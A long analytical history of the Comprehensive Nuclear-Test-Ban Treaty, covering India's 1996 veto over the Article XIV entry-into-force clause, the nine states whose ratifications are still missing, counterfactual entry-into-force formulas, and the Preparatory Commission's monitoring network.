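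Many other governments shared India's aim. In August, 28 of the Conference's 30 non-aligned members proposed a programme for eliminating nuclear weapons in three phases by 2020. Mexico, one of the sponsors, regretted that the treaty contained no commitment to total elimination, yet asked the committee to approve the text as soon as possible. Unlike India, which made disarmament a condition of the test ban, most of these governments treated it as the next thing to negotiate.

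India's second complaint was that the treaty banned only explosions. In June 1995 it had proposed banning "any release of nuclear energy" caused by compressing fissile or fusion material, which would have covered subcritical experiments. It also wanted the word "explosion" dropped from the basic obligation so that the ban would cover laboratory work and computer simulation, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. Salman Haidar, India's foreign secretary, told the Conference on 21 March 1996 that the treaty should halt the "qualitative development, upgrading and improvement of nuclear weapons", the United Nations (1996) reported.

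This criticism was fair, because the bargain was unequal. A state can build a simple fission bomb without testing it, but would struggle to develop an advanced weapon under the ban. The United States could check its computer models against records from hundreds of past explosions, so India stood to lose a good deal more. Egypt and Cuba made much the same criticism and called the text another partial test ban.

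India's proposal for a wider ban was much weaker than its criticism of the treaty, because the ban would have been hard to verify. Nobody can detect a computer simulation from outside the building. Mistry points out that even a ban on subcritical experiments would have needed inspectors at laboratories and test sites around the clock, which most governments would have refused. India had asked for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993, but by early 1996 its short-staffed negotiators had decided to concentrate on the scope of the ban and leave verification aside. The wider ban would therefore have depended on trusting the five nuclear-weapon states, whose good faith India doubted.

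Holum replied to the scope objection that maintaining old warheads is "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". He listed projects that the ban would stop or severely limit, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. He was probably right that the treaty would constrain the five, though it would constrain India more.

India began citing national security late in the talks. In March Haidar had said that India did not believe it needed nuclear weapons for its security. On 20 June Ghose said that neighbouring countries were continuing their weapons programmes, "either openly or in a clandestine manner", and that India could not accept "any restraints on its capability" while others refused to disarm. She meant China and Pakistan. China had exploded a device twelve days earlier, but it had been testing throughout the talks. The larger change since March was in India's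 government. Mistry thinks Ghose's new argument was partly aimed at Indian voters, though he notes that the Indian press did not emphasize it.

This may still have been India's most candid objection. China was about to end its testing programme after 45 explosions. A ban would have given India some benefit by stopping China from testing again and Pakistan from starting, but it would also have limited India permanently to one test. Better wording could not have solved that problem. In raising the objection, India also came close to admitting what American officials suspected, that it wanted to remain free to build a tested arsenal.

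### From the June statement to the August veto

Ramaker's draft of 28 May required 37 hosts of monitoring facilities, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. In her speech of 20 June, Ghose said that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form and would not accept any language affecting its sovereign right to decide whether to join, according to the United Nations' *Conference Welcomes 23 New Members* (1996). At the same meeting de Icaza, the Mexican ambassador, warned that a single state could delay the whole treaty for reasons that had nothing to do with testing.

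On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the International Monitoring System and asked for all mention of them to be deleted from the draft. A state that withdrew its facilities no longer belonged on the draft's list. As Mistry explains, the treaty could then have entered into force while India stayed outside it.

That evening the delegations met to discuss the clause. Weston, the British ambassador, reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony and could not be bullied. Weston also told the German and Japanese delegates, who wanted a looser clause, that their role was only to pay for the treaty. Some diplomats later blamed him for the final breakdown with India. Johnson, who reports these remarks, dates them to 26 June in one passage and 20 June in another, and adds that Weston read most of them from a written statement.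 By the evening of the 26th, India had already announced its refusal and sent the letter about its stations, so the quarrel probably damaged goodwill more than it changed votes.

Two days later Ramaker replaced the station hosts with the 44 states of Annex 2, which put India back under a condition it had just found a way to escape. Inder Kumar Gujral, the foreign minister, made this the centre of his complaint. In *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Gujral, 1996), he told Parliament on 26 August that the clause was "suddenly introduced on 28 June", after India had refused the text and withdrawn its stations. The new list did appear then, but Ramaker had sought to require India's ratification since 28 May, and Ghose had objected to that requirement on 20 June.

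India grew more aggrieved over the following weeks. On 26 July Clinton promised to support Ramaker's text "without change", according to the record of the Conference on Disarmament, and the United States urged others to do the same. China, however, wanted to make it harder to order an inspection on a suspected violator's territory. The June text required a majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes, to approve one. After China held talks with the United States, the requirement rose to 30. Indian newspapers concluded that the text could be changed for a recognised nuclear power but not for India.

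On 8 August Ghose offered to drop India's demand that entry into force depend on a disarmament timetable, and proposed that the treaty start once any 65 states had ratified, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. She said India would block the text if it remained on the list. The same day Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, wrote to Gujral that the United States did not read Article XIV as allowing international sanctions against India, and offered to record this in a formal exchange of notes. Gujral replied that one government's promise could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty. Ramaker reported the next day that he had found no way forward on the clause.

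India then used its veto at three points:

1. In the committee on the test ban, it refused to accept the treaty text or to let the committee pass the text to the full Conference. On 16 August the committee adopted a report that recorded the lack of consensus and left the treaty out.
2. On 20 August the full Conference adopted this report. Ghose told the meeting that India would not let the treaty go to the General Assembly in any form.
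3. On 22 August Pakistan proposed sending the report to the Assembly "for information", without the treaty. India refused, with Iran's support.

The last refusal surprised Western delegations, some of which had tried to assure India that nobody would force it to sign if it let the text through. Munir Akram, the Pakistani ambassador, said that such "gestures of appeasement" had ensured the veto. Gujral told Parliament that a special report was unnecessary because the Conference's annual report would reach the Assembly's next session anyway. But that session opened on 17 September, and the treaty's supporters wanted the text adopted before then. Johnson sees the refusal as a last attempt to deny the treaty legitimacy.

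### Did naming India cause the veto?

George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned in an early June memo, quoted by Johnson, that giving India a "make-or-break" position "would create a hot-button political issue in India". He thought India was unlikely to sign soon under any clause, so it was "self defeating" to make the treaty depend on its signature. He recommended changing the text enough that India's leaders would not rule out signing later, and then working on them over months and years, perhaps with inducements. This was the opposite of Weston's theory that isolation would bring India in.

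Perkovich was right about the politics. Mistry found that the sovereignty issue, which became prominent with the list of 28 June, provoked the most intense hostility to the treaty in India, more than disarmament or the threat from China. India's minority government could not easily give way on it.

Shah told the General Assembly on 9 September that India, though it had decided not to sign, would have let the treaty go forward if the entry-into-force clause had not been written to impose obligations on it. At his August press conference he said that the negotiators had "inexplicably" given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". India's conduct is consistent with these statements. In June it withdrew the stations that put it on the first list, and in August it proposed a number clause that would have given it no power to stop the treaty.

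RFE/RL (1996) reported on 20 August that Stephen Ledogar, the US disarmament ambassador, had called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. Ghose's statement about restraints on India's capability and the reports of test preparations support his claim. The offer of 8 August is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because India had good reason to expect Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan to reject it and so risked little by making it.

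But Ledogar's explanation fits India's refusal to sign better than it fits the veto. If India had cared only about keeping the option to test, Article XIV would have suited it well, because India could keep the ban from ever taking effect by staying out. A 65-state rule would have been worse for India, since the ban could have started without it and made an Indian test look like defiance of a treaty in force. A government with that single aim should have complained about Article XIV in public and been privately glad of it. Instead, India tried to get off the list and then used up much of its diplomatic goodwill fighting the clause.

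One reply to this argument is that a named holdout attracts pressure that an ordinary outsider escapes. India feared that the conferences under Article XIV might lead to sanctions. A government that wanted to keep its weapons option could reasonably prefer being one of many states outside a working treaty to being the state everyone blamed for a stalled one. If so, Ledogar may have been right about why India would not sign, and Shah about why it blocked the treaty.

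Being listed in Annex 2 did not by itself make a government hostile. The annex gave 43 other states the same unwanted veto as India. Iran, one of them, joined India in blocking the committee's report and then signed the treaty within days of its opening. Pakistan, also listed, voted for the text. Being listed did make India hostile, but its government had already decided not to join and was answering to an angry parliament.

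So the clause probably turned India from a state that would have stood aside into one that blocked the treaty. A looser clause is much less likely to have won India's signature in 1996, because the disarmament demand, the security argument and the election would all have remained. The effect on later years is harder to judge. Perkovich wanted above all to avoid a public refusal that future leaders would have to reverse, and the fight over Article XIV produced one. Yet Mistry also records the opposing view that political pressure had never brought India into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not name India, and was no more likely to bring it into the test ban.

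### Was it coercion?

India also made a legal argument. According to the Conference on Disarmament's report of 16 August, Ghose said that Article XIV "creates obligations for a country without its consent" and so broke customary international law. She accepted that other treaties had required ratification by named states, but said those states had always agreed to the terms, including the clause that named them, while India had repeatedly refused.

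The rule she relied on is in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which says that a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. But Article XIV does not require India to do anything. It makes the start of other states' obligations depend on India's ratification. If India never ratifies, it breaks no rule and does not have to explain why. The legal consequence falls on the states that have ratified, because they have to wait.

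In his assurances of 9 August, Ramaker ruled out Security Council enforcement and any duty on outsiders, and said that the article left every state free to decide whether to sign and ratify. Egypt and Algeria recorded similar readings of the conference paragraph. A chairman's statement is not part of a treaty, and seven Western delegations, including the American and British, insisted in the same report that national statements had no authority over the text. India could therefore say that the assurances were weaker than an amendment. But the assurances matched the ordinary meaning of the words, and none of the treaty's supporters offered a contrary reading.

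When a reporter asked Shah on 30 August what "implied coercion" meant, he answered that every country has a right to choose whether to sign, but that this text would not become a treaty unless 44 countries, including India, signed it. He was describing other states' dependence on India and did not identify a penalty for refusing.

The political complaint was sounder than the legal one. Britain had designed its position to isolate India, and its ambassador had talked about a hook. Ghose's point about earlier treaties was also good, though more as a matter of prudence than of law. Requiring ratification by a state that has accepted the clause is a way to hold it to its commitment, but India had made no commitment and had told the drafters so eight days before they wrote the final list. France supported the text even though its ambassador, Joëlle Bourgois, told the Conference on Disarmament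 on 27 June that one of the required states "might not join the club" and could delay the treaty indefinitely.

### The route through New York

The treaty's supporters needed a way to put the text before the General Assembly without the Conference's consent. They found one at the end of the 22 August meeting, after Pakistan's proposal failed and Egypt tried unsuccessfully to have the Conference's president send the report under a covering letter.

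The president was about to close the meeting when the Belgian ambassador, Baron Alain Guillaume, took the floor to thank his colleagues. During his speech he asked, on behalf of his government, for the draft treaty to be issued as an official Conference document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Governments often had the Conference circulate agreements they had made elsewhere, but Johnson writes that no delegation had ever needed to do this for a treaty the Conference itself had negotiated. The document, a letter from Belgium (1996) with the treaty attached, ran to 90 pages and received the number CD/1427. It gave the text official status, but not the Conference's approval.

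Ghose protested at the next meeting of the Conference on Disarmament, but it was too late. In a letter she read into the record, she noted that the document "transmits a text on which no consensus had been achieved".

A few hours after Guillaume's speech, Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador in New York, asked the UN Secretary-General to reconvene the Assembly. He relied on a December 1995 resolution, which India had supported, calling for a treaty to be ready to sign by the start of the next session. Australia then had CD/1427, which contained the treaty, reissued as a UN document and proposed a resolution to adopt the treaty. Butler called the resolution "merely procedural" and said a simple majority would be enough, according to IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996). Shah replied that the UN Charter required two-thirds for decisions on international peace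 and security. The dispute did not matter in the end, because 127 of the Assembly's 185 members, more than two-thirds, co-sponsored the resolution.

The Assembly voted on the afternoon of 10 September.

| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| For | 158 | Including the five nuclear-weapon states, Israel and Pakistan |
| Against | 3 | India, Bhutan, Libya |
| Abstaining | 5 | Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria, Tanzania |
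| Absent or unable to vote | 19 | Including North Korea, and several co-sponsors that had not paid their UN dues |

Opposition to the treaty was even weaker than the vote count indicates. Libya and the abstaining states complained about how the negotiations had gone or about Israel's place in the treaty's Middle East group, but did not adopt India's case as a whole. Shah and Ghose told reporters the next day that India had not lobbied for votes and was prepared to stand alone, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). They also pointed out that many governments that voted for the treaty had criticised the same features of it.

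India's objection to the procedure won more sympathy. Shah argued that the December resolution let the Assembly resume only to endorse a treaty that the Conference had approved, and no such treaty existed. Ghose said that the adopted text was "identical to" a Conference text but was not one. She asked how anyone could negotiate at the Conference in good faith if states that disliked the result could take the matter to New York. Russia and China voted for the treaty but would not co-sponsor the resolution, because they did not want to endorse bypassing the Conference. Pakistan blamed India for the deadlock but said in advance that it would regret any procedure that bypassed the Conference, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Several non-aligned states asked that the manoeuvre set no precedent.

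Shah argued that India's veto deserved the same respect as other governments' vetoes. A large majority in Geneva had wanted a committee to negotiate nuclear disarmament, he said, and when one or two governments vetoed it, the majority respected the rules and did not go to the Assembly.

The Assembly had never promised to follow the Conference's rules. In practice, though, a bypass is useful only when the states that have to carry out a treaty are willing to join it. All five nuclear-weapon states supported the test ban, whereas a disarmament treaty adopted over their objections would not have bound any government with a recognised arsenal. After the vote of 10 September, India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but it could still refuse to ratify it. The vote also damaged the Conference, because a veto there now gave less protection to any state that might find itself in a small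 enough minority.

The Assembly was also the last place where a majority could have changed Article XIV, the entry-into-force clause, before the treaty opened for signature. No government had a veto there, and India had submitted a draft resolution to amend the preamble, the scope of the ban and Article XIV. The co-sponsors had enough votes to defeat any amendment, and strong reasons to do so, because their case depended on presenting the text exactly as it had come out of Geneva and Russia had warned that it would seek its own changes if others reopened the text. India abandoned its amendments. The Assembly adopted the treaty nineteen days after the final veto in Geneva, without changing Article XIV, which had provoked that veto. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force as long as it contained Article XIV.

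## Collecting the 44 ratifications

Ghose's prediction has held for thirty years, but India is now only one of nine Annex 2 states that have not ratified the treaty.

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty on 7 July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But neither Tonga nor the 22 other states that have ratified since early 2012 are on the Annex 2 list. The last Annex 2 state to ratify was Indonesia, on 6 February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021).

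The treaty is no closer to the 44 ratifications it needs than when Johnson finished her history. In January 2009, 35 Annex 2 states had ratified. Indonesia later became the 36th, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving 35. Total ratifications rose from 148 to 179 over the same years.

Thirty-six of the 44 states were listed only so that the other eight would not be singled out. Thirty-three of them have ratified, but Egypt, Iran and North Korea have not. They are three of the nine states that now keep the treaty from entering into force because they have not ratified it. North Korea is an unusual case because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

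### The nine and their conditions

Six of the nine states have signed the treaty and three have not, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026). The last column of the table shows what each state appears to be waiting for. Much of this information comes from outside accounts, because few of these governments have set out a formal condition.

| State | Signed | What it appears to be waiting for |
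|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | A two-thirds majority in the Senate |
| China | Yes | The United States, and perhaps India |
| Russia | Yes; ratified in 2000, withdrew in 2023 | The United States |
| Israel | Yes | A better regional situation |
| Egypt | Yes | Israel, and perhaps Iran |
| Iran | Yes | Israel |
| India | No | A different treaty, or a different Article XIV |
| Pakistan | No | India |
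| North Korea | No | No particular state, as far as outsiders can tell |

### The Senate vote of October 1999

The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, which is 67 votes in a full Senate, so the treaty fell 19 short, though ORF, an Indian think tank, describes the 51–48 vote as a narrow margin.

Opponents argued that other countries could cheat without being caught, and that the United States could not be sure its warheads would work without testing them. Johnson thinks these arguments mattered less than the timing. The vote split along party lines when relations between Clinton and the Republican majority were bitter, and the administration had done little beforehand to make its case.

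In January 2000 Clinton asked General John Shalikashvili to prepare for a second attempt at ratification. In his report, Shalikashvili answered the charge about cheating by concluding that the monitoring system could detect an explosion of 10 tons or less at Russia's Arctic test site, and one of 500 tons anywhere in the world. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons. His findings came too late to help, because George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty, became president in January 2001.

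Barack Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". Johnson estimated that Obama would need every Democratic senator and about eight Republicans. Obama never put the treaty to a vote. Donald Trump has since threatened to resume testing, according to the Arms Control Association, and a second Senate vote now looks remote.

ORF calls the 1999 vote the main reason other countries have held back. That may be true of China, but it cannot be true of India, which had refused three years earlier, or of Pakistan, which was already waiting for India.

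### Who is waiting for whom

For years Chinese diplomats told other governments that the National People's Congress was still considering the necessary legislation. This is a weak explanation for a delay of three decades, since the Congress rarely resists the government. ORF and *CTBT the unfinished agenda*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, both report that China has made its ratification depend on that of the United States. An analyst quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also expected China to ratify if the United States did. Johnson had the same impression, but thought China might be waiting for India as well, in which case US ratification alone would not be enough.

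The link between Pakistan's decision and India's is the best documented, because Pakistan has declared it openly. But Johnson warned in 2009 that it might no longer hold. The United States had just concluded a civilian nuclear trade agreement with India and offered nothing similar to Pakistan, whose leaders resented this. She thought Pakistan might now demand something in return for joining, even if India joined.

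Israel looks like the easiest of the three Middle Eastern states to win over. It participates fully in the work of the treaty's organisation, and The News International quotes its position on ratifying as a "matter of when rather than if". Benjamin Netanyahu, its prime minister, said in 2016 that the decision depended on the regional context and the right timing. Israel also worries about inspectors at Dimona, the site of its main reactor. Johnson repeats a report that Israel would have ratified years earlier but the Bush administration talked it out of it, though she names no source.

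Egypt appears to be waiting for Israel and perhaps for Iran. Iran is unlikely to ratify before Israel does, and it can point to Israel, Egypt and the United States when asked about its own delay. As members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Egypt and Iran have already given up the right to test, so they would lose very little by ratifying the test ban, but withholding ratification gives them something to bargain with.

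States that distrust each other can ratify together. France and the United Kingdom deposited their ratifications on the same day, 6 April 1998, and Johnson suggests that India and Pakistan could do the same. She doubts that the Middle Eastern states would, because a joint ceremony would mean admitting that each had been waiting for the others.

If all these links held, two decisions could secure most of the missing ratifications. American ratification might bring in China and Russia, and perhaps Israel, which could release Egypt and Iran. Indian ratification would bring in Pakistan. North Korea would still be outside the treaty. Johnson concluded in 2009 that entry into force depended politically on the leaders of the United States and India. Her conclusion assumes that states would act as they have suggested, which nobody has been able to test. China has lost nothing by letting others believe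 that it will follow the United States, because the United States has never ratified.

### India since the vote in New York

In May 1998 India exploded several nuclear devices underground and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan followed within weeks. Both have observed voluntary moratoriums on testing since.

The tests removed one of India's reasons for refusing the treaty, which was that it had carried out only one nuclear explosion. For a time, India softened its earlier position of "not now, nor later". Vajpayee, who was prime minister again, told the General Assembly in September 1998 that India was ready to conclude its talks with other governments so that the treaty's entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. According to The News International, India and Pakistan were both under immense pressure to sign.

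Most of that pressure depended on the United States, which could hardly insist on a treaty its own Senate had rejected. The Bush administration stopped trying, and its nuclear trade agreement with India, negotiated in 2007 and 2008, did not mention the test ban. Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate rules for nuclear exports, wanted to make Indian ratification a condition of trade, but Johnson writes that they could not without American support.

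India has still not signed. In 2016, ORF repeated the 1996 objections almost unchanged and said that supporters would have to amend Article XIV and accept that some states would stay outside the treaty. Johnson argues that India, having tested, could now strengthen its claim to be a responsible nuclear power by making its testing moratorium legally binding. The argument is reasonable, but India got much of its recognition as a responsible power through the trade agreement, without giving up anything on testing.

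### Russia takes its ratification back

Russia ratified the treaty in June 2000. In October 2023 its parliament voted to withdraw the ratification, and President Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 November. Russia remains a signatory, and its government presented the withdrawal as matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it.

The withdrawal did little to change what Russia could lawfully do. Under Article XIV, the ban could not bind Russia while the United States stayed out, so ratification had not exposed Russia to the one-sided obligation that Berdennikov says Moscow feared. As a signatory, Russia must still refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. But it regained a veto over the treaty's entry into force. Even if the other eight holdouts all ratified, the treaty could not take effect until Russia ratified again.

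Russia's withdrawal was also easier than it would have been if the treaty had been in force. Under Article IX, a party may leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give six months' notice. Russia's departure would also not have ended the treaty for the other parties, because under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention a multilateral treaty does not normally end just because it drops below the number of parties it needed to start. This protection does not apply before entry into force. A named-state clause requires all the ratifications to exist at once, so the longer they take to collect, the more changes of government and policy each one has to outlast.

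On 24 September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, blamed the deadlock on the position of several states, "first of all the United States", RIA Novosti reported. But the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists Russia among the nine states whose ratifications are still missing.

### Fourteen conferences

Article XIV gives the ratifying states one remedy, a conference, and they have used it. At the first conference, in Vienna in October 1999, 92 states heard more than fifty statements and unanimously adopted a declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences*. The US Senate rejected the treaty that month.

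A conference has followed every second year, and foreign ministers usually meet in the years between. In 2003 the ratifying states appointed Ramaker as their special representative to encourage ratification. The governments that most needed persuading were often absent. India and North Korea stayed away, as did the United States under Bush.

The Philippines and Sweden chaired the fourteenth conference in New York on 26 September 2025. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, describes a meeting dominated by worsening relations between states. China, Egypt and Israel spoke, according to the CTBTO speakers' list. Russia had attended every earlier conference but refused to attend this one, according to the *Foreign Ministry statement on the reasons for Russia's refusal to participate* (2025).

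The draft declaration of the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025) regretted that there had been "no tangible progress" since 2023 by the nuclear-weapon states that had yet to ratify. Participants adopted the final declaration by acclamation. The CTBTO reported one new ratification in those two years, by Papua New Guinea, which is not one of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires.

It is hard to say how much these meetings have achieved. When the first one opened, 51 states had ratified, 26 of them from Annex 2. Ten more Annex 2 states ratified afterwards, four of them within about nine months. But governments had also been ratifying quickly before the conference, and the treaty's organisation does much of the slow work of persuading them itself. Its head, Robert Floyd, met Tongan officials repeatedly for years before Tonga ratified. The conferences may have helped with governments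 that were willing but slow. ORF says that the first nine produced only "pious statements". That is harsh, but no Annex 2 holdout has ratified since 2012.

### Rerunning the rejected formulas

The negotiators in 1996 had to guess which states would ratify and when. The actual ratification dates now show when states would have satisfied each formula the negotiators rejected.

In this exercise, every state is assumed to ratify on the day it actually did. The treaty would enter into force 180 days after the condition is met, as in the final treaty, but never before 24 September 1998. Russia would count as having ratified from 30 June 2000 until it withdrew its ratification.

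For example, Japan proposed requiring any 30 ratifications. Fiji was the first to ratify, in October 1996, and New Zealand was the thirtieth, on 19 March 1999. Adding 180 days gives 15 September 1999. The other entries use the same calculation.

| Formula | Condition met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: any 30 | 19 March 1999 | In force 15 September 1999 |
| Australia and Indonesia: any 60 | 12 July 2000 | In force 8 January 2001 |
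| India, August 1996: any 65 | 20 September 2000 | In force 19 March 2001 |
| Ramaker, 20 June 1996: 75 within five years, if the listed states had not all ratified | 14 March 2001 | In force 23 March 2002, unless a conference refused |
| Australia, February 1996: long list with a waiver conference | Conference possible from 24 September 1998 | In force if the conference agreed |
| Austria: conference on provisional application | Conference possible from 10 October 1998 | Provisional application only, if states agreed |
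| Sweden: 40, including the five | Never | United States and China missing |
| United States: the five, then a waiver conference | Never | United States and China missing |
| United States: 95 percent of a list | Never | 42 of the 44 needed, 36 at best |
| Iran: 65 of 68 | Never | 60 at best |
| Russia: 65, including every state with reactors or a nuclear research programme | Never | All nine holdouts missing |
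| Britain and France: every Conference member | Never | All nine holdouts missing |
| China: every Conference member and reactor state | Never | All nine holdouts missing |
| Britain, March 1996: the eight | Never | Three of the eight at best |

Every rule that requires only a set number of ratifications would have been met within five years of signature. Every rule that requires all five nuclear-weapon states to ratify would still be unmet, because the United States and China have not ratified. That includes the second American proposal, whose waiver conference could have excused India only after the United States had ratified, which the Senate would have blocked.

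Even the 95 percent rule would have failed, because it allows only two of the 44 states to be missing, and at least eight have been missing at all times. A threshold of 80 percent would have been just low enough, since it requires 36 ratifications, the total from Indonesia's ratification until Russia's withdrawal. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's ratification in September 2004 would have met a threshold of 75 percent, or 33 states.

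The fallback in Ramaker's paper of 20 June would probably have brought the treaty into force in March 2002. It required 75 ratifications, and 81 states had ratified by the fifth anniversary of the treaty's opening for signature. Russia, which disliked the paper, might well have asked for a conference to stop the treaty from taking effect, but 54 of the 81 states could have outvoted it. Russia could then have delayed its own membership.

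These dates would mean little if states had ratified early only because they knew the treaty would not bind them soon. Russia is the most likely example, but clauses that require only a number of ratifications do not depend on any one government. Without Russia, the sixtieth ratification would have come on 7 September 2000, less than two months after it actually did. If twenty of the early ratifiers had held back, it would still have come on 17 September 2001.

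A real starting date might also have led some governments to ratify sooner. Johnson points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed ratifications from any 65 states. The Clinton administration warned senators that the United States would lose posts and influence if the Convention started without it, and won their approval in April 1997, days before entry into force. Under Japan's rule, the test ban would already have been in force for four weeks when the Senate voted on it in October 1999. It is unclear whether this would have changed 19 votes, because the chemical treaty is only one case and did not affect the American nuclear arsenal.

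A ban in force would also have left out most of the eight states it was written for. Of these, it would have bound only France and the United Kingdom on 15 September 1999, though by 2001 it could have bound Russia too. Weston's objection to plain numbers was therefore largely right. There would have been some gain, but it would have been limited mainly to binding obligations and short-notice inspections among the members, perhaps including Russia. No formula would have brought the ban into force before India and Pakistan tested in May 1998.

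Striking India off the list in 1996 would probably have avoided its veto in the Conference on Disarmament, but it would not have brought the treaty into force. Ratifications from eight of the remaining 43 states would still be missing today. The US Senate's objections in 1999, about cheating and the reliability of warheads, did not depend on whether India was named. Pakistan would have kept its own veto but lost the assurance that the ban could not start without India. Even if all three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been removed from the list, ratifications would still have been missing from the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, and later from Russia.

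Even if the drafters had foreseen all nine holdouts and named only the other 35 states, all of them willing to ratify, they would still have had to wait for Vietnam until 2006, Colombia until 2008 and Indonesia until February 2012. The ban would have entered into force on 4 August 2012, nearly sixteen years after Clinton signed it.

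## Operating a treaty that is not in force

Before the test ban had the 44 ratifications it needed, its signatories built most of the system meant to verify it. They could do this because they gave the work its own legal basis. On 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, they set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, and its secretariat started work the following March. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Commission's two tasks are to promote ratification and to have the verification system ready when the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO itself will exist only from then, though the Commission already uses its name.

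### Members and money

Every state that signs the treaty joins the Commission and owes annual dues. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel therefore help to run a verification system for a treaty they have not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed, have no seat. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to CTBTO Vienna International Centre* (2026) calls the country's C$7.8 million payment "a legally binding obligation of membership". A member that falls far enough behind on its dues loses its vote, as the United States did in May 2007. It then owed $38 million and was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, The Washington Times (2007) reported.

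The Commission's budget was $139.3 million in 2025 and is the same in 2026, with no allowance for inflation. At the end of 2025 the Commission had 325 staff, about two-thirds of them working on verification. It had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier. If dues were meant to cover the whole budget, the gap was roughly $22 million.

The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 91 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full by 21 June and 28 that had paid in part. Of the six signatories delaying the treaty's entry into force, Israel had paid in full, and China, Russia and Egypt had paid in part. The United States and Iran were on neither list. Governments often pay late in the year, so the June figures don't prove that either country is refusing to pay, but a long delay by the United States would do more damage than one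 by any other state.

### The monitoring network

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when it is complete. At the end of 2025, 307 of them were certified, meaning that they had met the Commission's technical standards and were in operation.

| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Shocks in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
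| Auxiliary seismic stations | Shocks in the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some sites, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactivity in samples sent from stations | 16 | 14 |

The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there matches signals from different stations to find events, analysts check the results, and the Centre sends bulletins to the members. Governments have to judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

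The Commission does all this without a treaty in force, but its position is less secure than it would be under the treaty. Only 42 of the 89 host countries have agreements in force that give it the tax exemptions and other privileges it needs to maintain its stations. In the others, it depends more on the host's goodwill. Host countries must also pay to run their own auxiliary seismic stations, which the CTBTO says is seriously difficult for some developing countries.

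Equipment has also grown old before the treaty could take effect. In 2025 the Commission worked on 62 projects to replace or rebuild parts of certified stations and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. In May 2026 the European Union said the frozen budget threatened this upkeep and asked for contingency plans in case dues stayed unpaid, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026). The EU raised the same worry in August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

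### North Korea's test of October 2006

On 9 October 2006 North Korea exploded its first nuclear device, underground in the northeast of the country. Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations recorded it, and within two hours members had a first estimate of its time, place and magnitude. The signal looked like an explosion rather than an earthquake, but members could not tell from it whether the explosion was nuclear, because a large charge of conventional explosive shakes the ground in much the same way.

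Radioactive gas can settle that question. A nuclear explosion produces xenon-133, which does not react with the surrounding rock and can seep to the surface through cracks. Half of it decays every 5.2 days, so any xenon-133 in an air sample must be recent. About two weeks after the test, when about 16 percent of the original amount was left, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of the gas. Analysts followed the winds backwards and found that it could have come from North Korea.

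The treaty provides two further steps for a case like this, but neither was available because the treaty was not in force. First, a member can demand an explanation through the Executive Council, and the suspected state has 48 hours to reply. Second, a member can request an on-site inspection, and the Council has 96 hours to decide. If it approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. Up to 40 inspectors can search as much as 1,000 square kilometres, and the inspected state cannot refuse.

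In 2006 the lack of an inspection made little difference, because North Korea had announced the test. An inspection would have mattered more if North Korea had denied the test and no gas had escaped. Even then, a looser entry-into-force clause would not have helped. If the treaty had taken effect in 1999 under Japan's rule of any 30 ratifications, North Korea would not have been a party and would have had no duty to admit inspectors.

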